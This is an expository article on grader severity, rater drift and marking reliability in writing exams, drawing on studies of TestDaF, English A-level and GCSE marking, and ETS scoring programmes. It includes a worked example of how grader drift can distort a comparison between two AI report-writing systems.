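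In April 2002, 1,359 people took the writing section. Two graders independently read each essay. They came from a panel of 29 experienced teachers of German whom the institute had selected, trained and licensed. Each grader gave the essay one of four levels (below 3, 3, 4 or 5) on three criteria: global impression, treatment of the task, and linguistic realisation, which covers vocabulary, sentence structure and correctness. The examinee's result was the average of the six scores, rounded to a level. Examinees with at least a 4 in every section of the exam meet the language requirement for university admission.

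Thomas Eckes, a researcher at the TestDaF Institute, wanted to know how much a result depended on which two graders had read the essay. The graders' average scores couldn't show this because each grader had read a different set of between 29 and 206 essays, so a low average could mean a severe grader or weak essays. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) separated graders' severity from the quality of the essays with the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989.

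### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts which score a particular grader will give a particular text on a particular criterion. Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − threshold(k)

P(k) is the probability of band k (a TestDaF level, for example), and P(k − 1) is the probability of the band below. Dividing P(k) by P(k − 1) gives the odds of the higher band. The natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits, and even odds are 0 logits.

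Ability is the quality of the examinee's writing, estimated from all their scores. Difficulty is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, or on the task if the exam has more than one. Severity is how strictly a grader scores, and a higher value lowers the odds of the higher of two adjacent bands for every text. The threshold is the extra difficulty of reaching band k from the band below, and it is the same for all graders. In the TestDaF data, the thresholds for levels 3, 4 and 5 were about −3.6, −0.1 and 3.7 logits, averaged over the three criteria. With an average grader and criterion, an examinee at 3.7 logits is equally likely to get a 4 or a 5.

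Suppose a text has an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring bands, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0. With a grader who is one logit more severe, the right-hand side becomes −1. The odds of the higher band are then e^−1, or 0.37, and the chance of getting it is 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. With a grader two logits more severe, the chance is 12%.

The most severe and most lenient TestDaF graders were 4.26 logits apart, about a third of the distance between the strongest and weakest examinees. If the most lenient grader was equally likely to give an essay a 3 or a 4, the most severe would have chosen the 4 over the 3 about once in 70 times. Eckes notes that graders differed this much despite extensive training, and that such a spread is not unusual for exams of this type.

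Estimating severity requires graders to share texts. If graders A and B each grade only their own pile and A's scores are lower, A could be the more severe grader or could have the weaker essays. A few essays graded by both can show which. Graders can also be linked indirectly, so A and C can be compared if A shares essays with B and B shares essays with C. Having two graders for every essay creates many such links. In a later TestDaF exam that Eckes and Jin analysed, one of the 18 graders also graded two essays from each of the other 17 graders' piles. In another, all 12 graders scored the same ten essays and then mostly graded alone, which takes much less time than grading everything twice.

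### How a fair average works

A fair average is the score that an examinee could expect from a grader of average severity. Examinee 813's six scores averaged 4.33, which rounds to level 4. One of the two graders was the most severe on the panel, at 2.17 logits, and the other was slightly more severe than average, at 0.26.

The software estimates the examinee's ability as the value at which the expected average from these two graders is 4.33. With the average thresholds above, that value is 4.35 logits, at which the expected scores are 4.09 from the more severe grader and 4.58 from the other. Setting severity to zero in the equation then gives this examinee a 65% chance of a 5, a 35% chance of a 4 and almost no chance of anything lower. The average of those levels, weighted by their probabilities, is 4.64. Eckes's figure is 4.65 because he used separate thresholds for each criterion.

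| | Examinee 813 | Examinee 504 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of the two graders (logits) | 2.17 and 0.26 | −1.67 and −2.08 |
| Observed average | 4.33 | 4.50 |
| Level from observed average | 4 | 5 |
| Estimated ability (logits) | 4.35 | 1.92 |
| Fair average | 4.65 | 4.03 |
| Level from fair average | 5 | 4 |

Examinee 504 had the higher observed score but two very lenient graders, and adjusting for their leniency puts this examinee below the other. Fair averages, which are scores adjusted for grader severity, would have changed the level of 183 examinees (13.5%) in the writing section and 17.1% of examinees in the speaking section, which had 31 graders.

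The adjustment removes the effect of the graders' severity but leaves the uncertainty from having only six scores. Examinee 813's estimated ability has a standard error of 0.83 logits. If that ability were one standard error lower, the fair average would be about 4.43, which is still a level 4. The case for moving examinee 504 down is much stronger, because an ability one standard error higher would also give a 4.

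After this analysis, TestDaF began to award fair scores, and its training put more emphasis on making each grader consistent than on making all graders equally severe. The language-testing specialist Tim McNamara had already recommended in 1996 accepting stable differences between graders "as a fact of life" and compensating for them. Training graders to be equally severe is hard, and fair scores make it unnecessary.

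### Consistent across essays, less so across criteria

Adjusting each grader's scores by a single number works only if the grader is about equally severe across examinees and criteria. Eckes tested this by looking for scores that were significantly higher or lower than the model predicted. Among grader-examinee combinations, 3.6% departed significantly from the prediction, no more than chance would produce. Among the 87 grader-criterion combinations, 37.9% did. A grader might, for instance, be severe on language and lenient on treatment of the task.

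Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data. Each grader gave an examinee only three scores, so even a strong dislike of one essay would rarely have been statistically significant. The average grader gave about 94 scores on each criterion, enough to detect quite small differences. The test is therefore good evidence that graders understood the criteria differently, but weak evidence that they didn't favor or dislike particular essays.

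Eckes considered the 37.9% less of a problem than it first seems, because the criteria are supposed to measure different things. It has little effect on the total score, since each grader scored every essay on all three criteria and a grader's harshness on one offsets leniency on another. It matters more if examinees receive a separate score for each criterion, or if different graders score different criteria. From autumn 2004, TestDaF graders scored nine more detailed criteria instead of three.

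Scores can also be too predictable. The model assumes a certain amount of random variation, and 7 of the 29 graders showed clearly less. Eckes suggests this may come from the halo effect, which produces rows of identical scores, or from central tendency, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. A grader who gives nearly everyone a 3 or a 4 will seldom be far from a colleague's score, so central tendency can look like reliability.

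Eckes and Jin estimated central tendency directly, with a model by Kuan-Yu Jin and Wen-Chung Wang that multiplies the thresholds by a weight for each grader:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − difficulty − severity − weight × threshold(k)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary model. A larger weight pushes the thresholds apart, so the middle bands cover a wider range of ability. Among the 18 graders of one exam, the weights ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. If the threshold for the top band is 3 logits, and an examinee's ability is also 3 after allowing for difficulty and severity, the ordinary model gives a 50% chance of the top band. The chance is 21% with a weight of 1.44 and 72% with a weight of 0.69.

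Two of these graders had almost the same severity but weights of 1.27 and 0.82. A severity adjustment treats them as nearly interchangeable, although the first would lower the scores of excellent essays and raise those of poor ones. Including the weights changed the examinees' rank order and improved the model's fit to the scores from both exams, though only slightly for one.

### The average grader as the standard

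The severity scale needs a zero point, and TestDaF sets it at the panel's average. A fair score is therefore the score an average member of this panel would give, which may not be the right one. If all 29 graders miss a flaw in an argument, everybody's fair score is too high by the same amount, and the model's statistics will not show the error.

The average also depends on who is on the panel, and it counts each grader once, however many essays they grade. This may be why the adjustments did not balance out. In the writing section, 140 of the 183 changes lowered scores, while in the speaking section 208 of 231 raised them. If lenient graders happened to read more of the essays, most examinees would have had graders who were more lenient than the panel's average.

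Eckes's check for gender bias has the same limit. Women scored 0.44 logits higher than men in writing, and the graders could see the examinees' full names. He looked for graders who were harder on one sex than their colleagues were, and after correcting for the number of comparisons he found none. But if all the graders had favoured women equally, the model would have counted this as ability. Eckes relied on earlier research, in which women wrote slightly better on average, to conclude that the graders as a group were not biased.

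*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) distinguishes an internal frame of reference, which compares graders with one another, from an external one, which compares them with benchmark scores that experts have usually agreed on. An external benchmark would show whether a panel is lenient as a whole, but it also makes the scores depend on the judgement of a few experts.

### Three analyses of the same exam marks

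The case for adjusting scores also depends on how much of the disagreement is due to severity, and estimates of that share can change with the statistical method. In *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a 2013 report for Ofqual, Baird, Hayes and colleagues applied three methods to three years of marks from the geography and psychology AS levels, exams that students in England usually take at about 17. Software split the papers into separate answers and distributed them at random among 21 to 37 markers per exam.

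Usually only one person marked each answer. As a check, markers also received some "seeded" answers, which the principal examiner had already marked, but they did not know which answers were seeded. Supervisors re-marked other answers, but they could see the original mark, so the two marks were not independent.

The researchers first used generalizability theory, which divides the variance of the marks among markers, questions, candidates and their combinations. In the ordinary marking, differences in markers' severity accounted for 3% to 6% of the variance in geography and about 1% in psychology. These shares look small partly because the answers were worth different numbers of marks, which adds variance unrelated to the markers.

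Severity also accounted for little of the variation in marks under multilevel modelling, a form of regression that allows for marks being grouped by marker, answer and question. In the seeded geography answers, the variance due to severity was 0.195, while the variance left over after allowing for marker, answer, question and team was 1.545. Baird and colleagues attribute most of the leftover variance to markers' idiosyncratic responses to particular answers. Removing severity would therefore remove about 11% of the disagreement between markers, compared with 39% among Starch's ten instructors in Wisconsin. The geography figure may understate severity's share for ordinary answers, since the examiners did not choose the seeded answers at random and may have picked some because they were hard to mark.

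In psychology, adjusting for examiner severity with a many-facet Rasch analysis changed a candidate's total by an average of 6.0 marks in 2009, 5.8 in 2010 and 1.5 in 2011. The highest total in 2009 was 61, so an average change of 6 marks would affect many grades.

The Rasch analysis relied mainly on answers that one person had marked, while the multilevel analysis excluded them. The Rasch figure also refers to a whole paper rather than one answer, and small effects can add up across answers. But the Rasch model assumes that markers keep the same order of severity for all candidates and questions, and the other two analyses suggest that much of the disagreement was specific to particular answers. The model also fitted badly for about 10% of the geography candidates and 4% to 8% of the psychology candidates.

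The average effect of six marks is hard to reconcile with the other Rasch results. The precision of the 2009 ability estimates implies that one logit was worth roughly 13 marks. The markers' severity had a standard deviation of 0.19 logits, or about 2.5 marks if one person had marked the whole paper. Several people marked each paper, so differences in severity should have partly cancelled out. The six-mark figure is therefore probably an error of the method or the calculation, and severity may have mattered less in these exams than the Rasch analysis suggests.

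Baird and colleagues also had the linking problem. Each marker belonged to one team, so the Rasch software treated the teams as separate groups with no common scale, and the researchers had to remove teams from the model. They recommend that exam boards instead seed all the answers of a random sample of candidates and have all or most of the markers mark them. That would show how reliable the total for a whole paper is, which neither the seeded answers nor the ordinary marking could establish.

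The geography markers' severity was not very stable either, correlating at only about 0.5 between one year and another.

### Models that let severity vary

Newer models drop some of the original model's assumptions, including that all graders are equally good at distinguishing strong work from weak. Suppose two graders each pass 60 of the same 100 essays, but one passes the best 60 and the other picks 60 at random. The original model gives them the same severity and has no term for the difference in how well they distinguish strong essays from weak ones.

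*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (Wang, Wu and Qiu, 2025) combines a grader's severity and "discrimination" into one index of capability. Its generalised model multiplies the student's ability by the grader's discrimination, so if discrimination is near zero, the chance of a pass hardly depends on the essay. The index is the rate at which a grader's chance of passing a student rises with the student's ability, averaged over all students. The best possible grader scores 1. A very severe grader scores lower even with perfect discrimination, because failing almost everyone gives little information about who is better. In a test on essays about four topics, graders were most capable on family and least capable on sport. The index so far works only for pass/fail scores, so it would need extending for a scale like TestDaF's.

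Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, went further and let severity vary from text to text:

bias towards this text = anchoring effect × quality of the previous text + a deviation specific to this grader and text

The model adds an anchoring bias to the grader's usual severity. If the anchoring effect is positive, a strong text makes the grader harsher on the next one. The model also lets the graders' average discrimination rise or fall as they work through their texts, as it might with practice or fatigue.

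The researchers tried the model on odour ratings because the order in which people gave them had been recorded. One hundred people each rated ten odours for qualities such as pleasantness and familiarity. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth and ninth, then fell slightly. The evidence for anchoring was weak. Some people had large estimated effects, but the margins of error included zero.

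Most of the improvement came from a simpler change, which was to allow each grader a separate bias towards each odour, and each odour its own difficulty on each quality. This reduced WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy for which lower is better, from 11,159 for a model with constant severity to 9,660. Adding order effects reduced it only to 9,646. People's tastes in smells presumably differ more than experts' opinions of essays, so the gain for essays may well be smaller. But the result fits the geography marks, where graders' responses to particular answers mattered much more than their general severity.

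These models can estimate a grader's bias towards one text only if the grader gives it several scores, usually on several criteria. The bias is whatever pushes all those scores in the same direction, which includes both the halo effect and sincere disagreement about quality. If most of a panel cared more about spelling, the model would count the opinion of one of Diederich's readers who cared most about ideas as bias.

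## Training graders and detecting drift: the Golden State Examination

A severity correction works only while the grader's severity stays roughly the same. The geography markers' severity in one year did not predict their severity in the next well. Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, describes work by Harik and colleagues on a clinical skills exam, where severity estimates improved the scores for a month or two but were useless or even harmful after five or six. Large testing programmes therefore also try to train graders to a common standard before they start, and keep checking them afterwards.

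### How a testing programme calibrates its graders

*Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the usual training sequence for graders at ETS. Graders first study anchor texts, which are sample answers whose scores experts have already settled, along with the reasons for each score. They then score a practice set, and the trainer asks for everyone's scores before explaining the expert score. Finally, each grader takes a qualifying test alone. Anyone who fails gets more training and one more attempt, and anyone who fails again cannot score during that shift. Those who pass must qualify again at the start of every shift.

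The pass mark may not be very demanding. *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016) reports that a test on a six-point essay scale might require graders to match the expert score exactly on 25 of 50 essays, with no more than two scores off by more than a point. The experienced graders in that study gave 42% of essays a 4 and 47% a 3 or a 5. On a set with that spread, someone who gave every essay a 4 would match the expert score on about 21 of the 50 and be off by more than a point on about six, so they would be more likely to fail the second condition than the first.

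Once scoring begins, graders work in teams of 6 to 10, and an experienced grader called the scoring leader monitors each team. McClellan describes four kinds of check.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backscoring | The leader reviews essays the grader has already scored | Mistakes the leader shares |
| Validity responses | Graders unknowingly score essays that already have an expert score | Trouble with borderline essays |
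| Double scoring | Two graders score the same essay | Mistakes both graders share |
| Trend scoring | Graders rescore essays from an earlier session | Mistakes common to both sessions |

Validity responses work like the seeded answers in the geography exam. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives the example of a programme in which about every 20th essay is a validity response. They are the only check in the table that compares graders' scores with an agreed expert score, but experts choose them as clear examples of a score level. In the same programme, staff reviewed any anchor text on which fewer than 60% of graders gave the agreed score, and moved some borderline texts into the training material. A grader can therefore do well on validity responses and still score inconsistently on essays that are hard to place.

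Backscoring has a different weakness, because a leader who has seen the first score tends to agree with it. *Rater Accuracy and Training Group Effects in Expert and Supervisor-Based Monitoring Systems* (Baird, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) compared two checks on 567 examiners marking A-levels, the exams that English students take at about 18. Each examiner marked five scripts that the principal examiner had already marked, without seeing those marks. They also sent five of their own marked scripts to a supervisor, who could see their marks. With analytic rubrics, the typical examiner's marks differed from the principal examiner's by 1.4% of the maximum mark, but from the supervisor's by only 1.0%. With holistic rubrics, the gaps were 2.7% and 2.0%. Examiners chose which of their own scripts to send, which may partly explain why their marks were closer to the supervisor's.

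### What training changes

Cushing Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to model rater training effects*, followed eight experienced and eight inexperienced graders of a UCLA English placement test for students whose first language was not English. They scored overlapping subsets of 60 essays for content, rhetorical control and language, before and after training. Cushing Weigle analyzed the scores with FACETS, software for fitting the many-facet Rasch model. Before training, the inexperienced graders tended to be more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed that gap and made most of the 16 more consistent, but they still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concluded that training does more to make each grader's scores predictable than to make different graders give the same scores.

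In this analysis, graders are more consistent the closer their scores come to what the model predicts from the quality of the essay and the grader's severity. That prediction depends partly on other graders' scores, so a grader who always puts ideas ahead of grammar can look inconsistent even if they would give every essay the same score again next week. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from graders learning to value the same things. Because all 16 graders went through the training, its effect can't be separated from that of practice.

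Retraining also did not change how lenient or severe examiners were in a 1997 study by Lunz and O'Neill, cited in *Tools for the trade*, a paper on the reliability of marking in England's GCSE exams. The paper also cites Shaw, who found in 2002 that repeated rounds of training and feedback did not improve agreement between examiners of English as a foreign language.

Attali's study suggests that graders don't need much training to do reasonably well, provided the programme can reject the weak ones. He recruited 48 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. None had substantial grading experience. In training, which took an average of 32 minutes, they scored 20 essays and saw the correct score after each one. Eighteen passed, and 14 of them went on to score 100 more essays. Attali compared these 14 with 16 professionals who had each been scoring essays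 for the same test for at least nine months.

Real differences between essays accounted for 62% of the variance in the new graders' scores and 64% in the professionals'. The new graders differed less in severity (5% of the variance against 10%) but had more of the remaining disagreement (34% against 27%). Their scores predicted students' results on another essay and on a verbal reasoning test about as well as the professionals' did. The professionals' scores correlated better with the "true" scores (0.88 against 0.77), but Attali had calculated the true scores by averaging the professionals' own.

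Much of this success may be due to selection. Trainees earned three points for an exact match and one for a score that was off by one, and needed 38 points to pass. The median was 35. If the training essays had the usual spread of scores, giving every essay a 4 would also have earned about 35 points. The pass mark excluded trainees who did no better than that, and even among those who passed, those with higher training marks later scored more accurately. Attali had no group that scored without feedback, so we can't tell from the study how much trainees learned from the feedback.

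The training probably at least taught the 14 new graders how to use the scale. No essay received more than three different scores from them, and those scores were always adjacent. The grades from the untrained readers in Diederich's study varied far more, though there were more readers and their scale was longer.

Training in teams creates a further problem, because the team learns its leader's own standard. The A-level examiners trained in teams of about five. When Baird and colleagues compared their marks with the principal examiner's, differences between teams accounted for 16% of the unexplained variation in accuracy, and differences between examiners in the same team for only 6%. The team leaders had not set the correct marks in this comparison, so their re-marking could not have produced the differences between teams. The researchers suggest that each leader had created a local scoring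 culture during training. A team whose members agree with one another may therefore have learned a standard that differs from other teams' standards.

### Feedback to graders on the Golden State Examination

Graders still differ in severity after training, so a testing programme might try telling them about these differences while they work. In 2000, Wilson and Case reported trying this on a high-school mathematics exam, where they estimated each grader's severity every half-day and told the grader the result. According to Park, the graders could understand the feedback, but their severity still drifted, and the feedback helped some more than others.

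The next experiment used the Golden State Examination, a set of tests for high-school students in California. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied graders as they scored an economics essay. They divided the scoring into five successive periods and estimated every grader's severity in each, using a modified form of the linear logistic test model. The original model, which Gerhard Fischer published in 1973, breaks the difficulty of a test question into separate parts. Here one of the parts was the severity of the grader at the time:

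ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = ability − threshold(k) − grader's severity in this period

This is the many-facet Rasch model in simplified form, except that each grader has five severities instead of one.

Severe graders became milder and lenient ones stricter, so both drifted towards the mean. This may be an improvement, but there are other possible explanations. An estimate from one period contains some chance error, so some of the graders who look most severe in the first period will look closer to average in the second without having changed. That effect doesn't narrow the spread of the whole group, so comparing the spread in each period would help to rule it out. Graders might also have begun to play safe and avoid the ends of the scale. And, as with the TestDaF panel, the mean may not be the right standard.

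Hoskens and Wilson also tested whether feedback on severity helped graders. They gave the feedback to table leaders, who each led a group of graders, and the leaders interpreted it and passed it on. The researchers planned to compare graders who received feedback with a control condition, but the comparison was unsuccessful, and they believed the reason was contamination at the level of the table leaders. A leader who has learned that graders are being too harsh on short answers, for example, would find it hard to ignore this when talking to graders in the control condition.

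Suppose feedback brings a grader 0.4 logits closer to the average, and three-quarters of this benefit also reaches the control graders through the leaders. The experiment then compares an improvement of 0.4 with one of 0.3, and the 0.1 difference would be hard to detect even though the feedback worked well. But the same result would appear if feedback did almost nothing and both groups drifted towards the mean for some other reason. The failed comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether feedback works.

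A cleaner experiment would assign whole tables to one condition or the other and give no information to the leaders of the control tables. It would need many tables, though, because tables already differ from one another. Baird and colleagues note that one team in the Golden State study was significantly more severe than the others, and their own A-level results suggest that such differences are common. With only a few tables in each condition, one severe table leader could hide a real effect of the feedback or create a false one.

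*How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners*, a paper from Cambridge Assessment, describes a long-standing worry that examiners who are told partway through marking that they are too severe will overcompensate and become too lenient. Candidates marked later would then be held to a different standard from those marked earlier.

### New and experienced markers in England's writing test

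Experience did not protect markers against drift in Leckie and Baird's (2011) *Rater effects on essay scoring*, which compared new markers, experienced markers and team leaders on England's national writing test for 14-year-olds. The three groups were about equally accurate overall, and their accuracy changed in similar ways over time. But individual markers' accuracy varied significantly from one time to another.

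*Changes in the severity of marking*, a 2009 University of Bristol report on the 2008 test, reports how much markers' severity changed on average. Markers completed a series of checks in which they scored pupils' work that an expert panel had already marked. On the shorter of the two writing tasks, new markers began 0.9 of a mark below the panel and experienced markers 0.4 below. By the fifth check, new markers had become about half a mark more lenient and experienced markers about a quarter of a mark, which brought both groups closer to the panel. On the longer task, senior markers started 0.8 of a mark above the panel. Most of the other differences and changes were not statistically significant.

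Conditions during these checks may have been better than in ordinary marking. The markers knew they were being checked and could lose the job for poor marking. The checks also used only a few pieces of work, which were unlikely to represent all the pupils' writing. The figures are probably better evidence of what markers can do when they are careful than of how the average pupil's work was marked.

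### How rescoring old essays can give a false alarm

One programme in ETS's guide checks for drift across the whole panel each year by having graders rescore 2,000 essays from the previous three years, a method called trend scoring. The programme mixes these essays, unlabelled, with the new ones and compares the old and new scores separately for each original score from 1 to 5. Staff investigate if the average new score at any level differs from the original by 0.25 or more.

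Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that rescoring old essays can produce evidence of drift even when graders haven't changed. This can happen because programmes often choose equal numbers of essays from each score level so that rare scores are well represented.

If one grader passes 80% of the essays on an exam and a second grader passes 90% of those, then 8% of all essays pass with the first grader and fail with the second. If the two graders are interchangeable, another 8% fail with the first and pass with the second, so the second grader passes 40% of the essays that the first one failed.

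A year later, a programme rescores 50 of the old passes and 50 of the old fails, and the graders' standard has not changed. They will pass about 45 of the first group and 20 of the second. Many of the original fails were bad luck, and the rescoring corrects some of them. Total passes rise from 50 to 65, and a paired t-test, the usual check for a change in the average, gives a t of about 3.1. This looks like strong evidence that graders have become more lenient, even though their standard is the same.

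The programme can correct for this if some essays received two independent scores in the first year. It can calculate how often the second grader passed essays that the first had passed (90%) or failed (40%), and compare these rates with those from the rescoring. Here they match, so there is no drift. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, this approach detected drift well and rarely raised false alarms, while the usual analysis was not effective. They note that the same problem arises when comparing an automated scoring engine with its revised version.

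The ETS programme's 0.25 rule looks vulnerable to a similar error. An essay that first received a 5 on a five-point scale can only get the same score or a lower one when it is rescored. If three in ten graders would originally have given it a 4, its average on rescoring will be 4.7, and the programme will investigate drift that hasn't happened.

Graders can also drift in ways other than severity. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (2009) uses essays from an American exam in English literature to look for graders whose accuracy changes or who start using the scale's categories differently. Park simulated drift in both severity and discrimination, the ability to distinguish strong essays from weak ones. Drift in severity had very little effect on how accurately essays were sorted into score categories, while drift in discrimination had more. Park's model estimates each grader's standard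 along with the quality of the essays, so unlike a plain average of the scores, it can allow for a grader who has become stricter.

### Why a small drift matters more for groups

Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, researchers at the American test-scoring company Measurement Incorporated, measured drift across the 2016 to 2018 annual administrations of a testing programme used by several US states. They used validity responses as the fixed standard. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Graders became slightly more severe on short answers in English, and on essays they became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The researchers estimated that the combined drift changed a student's result by less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points.

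Changes in opposite directions partly cancel. NCIEA also points out that errors by human graders have little influence on a total score when they score only a few of the questions. For a student, an effect of less than one point is negligible next to the other sources of error in the result. For a comparison of one year's students with another's, it matters how large the difference between the two years is. Errors that differ from essay to essay average out over a large group, but drift affects them all in the same direction:

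typical error in one score = random error, plus drift

typical error in a group's average = random error / √(number of texts), plus drift

Suppose a company wants to compare two AI systems that write reports. A panel of experts grades 2,000 reports from system X in March and 2,000 from system Y in June, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and half of their variance is random error, so the random error in a single score has a standard deviation of 0.71. The true average is 3.5 for X and 3.4 for Y. Between March and June, the panel becomes 0.2 points more lenient, so about one report in five gets a point more than it would have in March.

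| | System X, graded in March | System Y, graded in June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True average on the March standard | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Effect of drift | 0 | +0.2 |
| Average the panel reports | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The drift hardly matters for a single report from Y. It raises the typical error in the score from 0.71 to 0.73, and the 0.25 rule would not flag it. But the drift reverses the comparison between the systems. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is only 0.03, so Y's lead of 0.1 is about three standard errors and looks secure. With 400 reports from each system, the standard error would have been 0.07 and the company might have suspected that the lead was due to chance, so grading more reports made it more confident in the wrong answer.

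To find the drift, the company could regrade 500 of X's reports in June, mixed in with Y's and without labels. It should choose them at random, since choosing equal numbers from each score level would risk the false alarm described above. On average, these reports would score 0.2 higher than they did in March. Subtracting that 0.2 from Y's average would put X ahead by 0.1 again, although the standard error would rise to 0.05 because the estimate of drift is uncertain. If the company can wait, it would do better to hold X's reports until June and have the panel grade both systems together in random order. Any drift would then affect both equally, and the company would not have to pay to grade 500 reports twice.

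## How often England's school exams give the definitive grade

A marking error that disappears in an average can still decide one student's grade if their mark is close to a grade boundary. Ofqual has tried to estimate how often this happens in England. According to Ofqual, more than 1.3 million students produced over 17 million exam scripts in summer 2025, and the exam boards issued about 6.5 million results. Most of the results were for GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and most of the rest were for A-levels.

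### Seeded scripts and definitive marks

Examiners do most of this marking on screen, and many mark one question for a large number of candidates rather than whole scripts. As in the geography exam, the boards mix in unannounced seeded answers, about one in 20, for which senior examiners have already agreed a "definitive" mark. If an examiner's marks differ from the definitive marks by more than a set tolerance, the board may give guidance, retrain the examiner or stop them from marking.

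The boards use seeds to check examiners. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) used 11.8 million marks on seeds, along with 600,000 answers that two examiners had marked independently, to estimate how often candidates get the "definitive grade", the one that the definitive marks would have given them.

The definitive mark is also a judgement, made by one or more senior examiners, often including the principal examiner, who leads the marking of the paper. Boards keep no formal record of who took part, according to *Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, an article from Cambridge Assessment.

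### From mark differences to grades

For each question, Rhead and colleagues subtracted the definitive mark from the examiner's mark and calculated the mean and variance of the differences. They then added up the questions on a paper:

mean difference for the paper = sum of the questions' mean differences

variance for the paper = sum of the questions' variances

The second line assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is plausible when different examiners mark them. Finally, they assumed that the total error follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve and calculated how much of it lies inside the grade.

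Their data include two 60-mark papers. On paper A, they estimated that 48% of candidates get exactly the definitive mark and 95% get within one mark of it. On paper B, the estimates are 21.5% and 59%. The errors have standard deviations of about 0.8 marks on paper A and 1.8 on paper B. If one grade runs from 36 to 41 marks on both papers, the chances of receiving the definitive grade are as follows.

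| Definitive mark | Paper A | Paper B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 or 41 | 74% | 61% |
| 37 or 40 | 97% | 79% |
| 38 or 39 | almost 100% | 89% |
| Average | 90% | 76% |

A definitive mark of 41 is the highest in its grade, so one extra mark moves the script up a grade. On paper B, the examiners' total is exactly 41 in 21.5% of cases. If errors are as often too high as too low, the total is below 41 in another 39% of cases, nearly all of them still within the grade. The candidate therefore gets the definitive grade about 61% of the time and a different grade, almost always the next one up, about 39% of the time.

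The width of the grade matters as much as the marking. If the grade covered 12 marks instead of six, the average for paper B would rise from 76% to 88% with no improvement in the marking. Grades are usually narrow because the exam has failed to spread candidates out, and Rhead and colleagues point out that exam design may matter as much as consistent marking.

A whole qualification gives the definitive grade more often than each of its papers does, by the same arithmetic. If a qualification consists of two papers like B, each grade is twice as wide, but the standard deviation of the errors is only √2 times as large, because errors on the two papers partly cancel. The average chance of getting the definitive grade rises from 76% to about 83%.

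### The 2016 and 2018 results

In 2015, examiners gave the definitive mark to 95% of about 2.2 million seeded physics answers. In 2016, the probability of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 across 18 physics qualifications. In English literature, nearly half of candidates did not get the definitive grade on a particular paper, as Dickens reported in *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*.

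In November 2018 Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira published an update, also called *Marking consistency metrics*. It covered 86 complete qualifications in 14 subjects and used candidates' real marks, where the 2016 calculation had assumed a distribution. The probability of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ran from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in an English language and literature one. (The conclusions of the update give the same two figures as the medians for those subjects.)

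The probability of getting the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95 for every qualification, but this adds little to what the probability of getting the definitive grade already shows. If errors follow a normal curve and candidates are spread evenly across the marks, a 0.52 probability of getting the definitive grade means that the errors have a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a grade. With errors of that size, about 97% of candidates would be within one grade of the definitive one.

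Consistency on six-mark questions hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. Exact agreement on these questions was similar to the rates in studies from other countries, which ranged from 46% to 75%.

Seeds, like ETS's validity responses, tend to be clear cases, so they may make the marking look better than it is. In *Marking consistency studies*, Holmes, Morin and colleagues checked this by having up to eight examiners each mark the same 100 scripts, mostly chosen at random, for each of 23 papers. The examiners' totals differed from the principal examiner's with a standard deviation of 7.1% of the maximum mark, against 5.2% for the same papers in the seed data. The two sets of figures correlated at 0.94, so largely the same papers were hard to mark in both. The true spread is probably between the two, because examiners may also have taken less care in the study, where no candidate's result was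 at stake.

On one AS history paper, the other examiners' marks were higher than the principal examiner's by an average of 11% of the maximum mark. Holmes and colleagues suggest that the group may have misunderstood the standard, or that the principal examiner's standard may have drifted in the eight months since the exam, in which case the "definitive" marks were the inaccurate ones.

### One grade in four

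In *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?*, the consultant Dennis Sherwood took each subject's probability of a definitive grade from the 2018 figures, weighted it by the number of candidates, and got an average of about 75%. At that rate, he concluded, about 200,000 of the previous summer's A-level grades and more than 1.3 million GCSE grades were wrong. The 14 subjects account for over 60% of all grades, and he calculated that 18% of grades would still be wrong even if every other subject were as reliable as mathematics.

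Sherwood described the data as scripts that two examiners had marked blind, but an experienced examiner pointed out in a comment on the article that about 99% of the data came from seeds. The 74% figure for economics is the chance that an ordinary examiner's grade matches the definitive one, although Sherwood took it as the chance that two different examiners would give the same grade. Two ordinary examiners would probably match less often, since both make errors, so he probably overstated how reliable the grades are.

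Ofqual objects to the word "wrong". In *Opportunities for improving quality of marking*, a statement that accompanied the 2018 research, it argues that expert examiners can give different but equally legitimate marks to the same answer. *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) describes an essay on the border between "clear" and "detailed" knowledge. If some examiners give it 7 and others 8, it would be hard to call either mark an error. Ofqual adds that not every mark is legitimate, and that boards should narrow the range with training and good mark schemes (their term for rubrics).

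Rhead and colleagues argue that the probability of getting a *legitimate* mark must be higher than their published figures. Nobody can calculate how much higher, because exam boards record only one mark for each seed.

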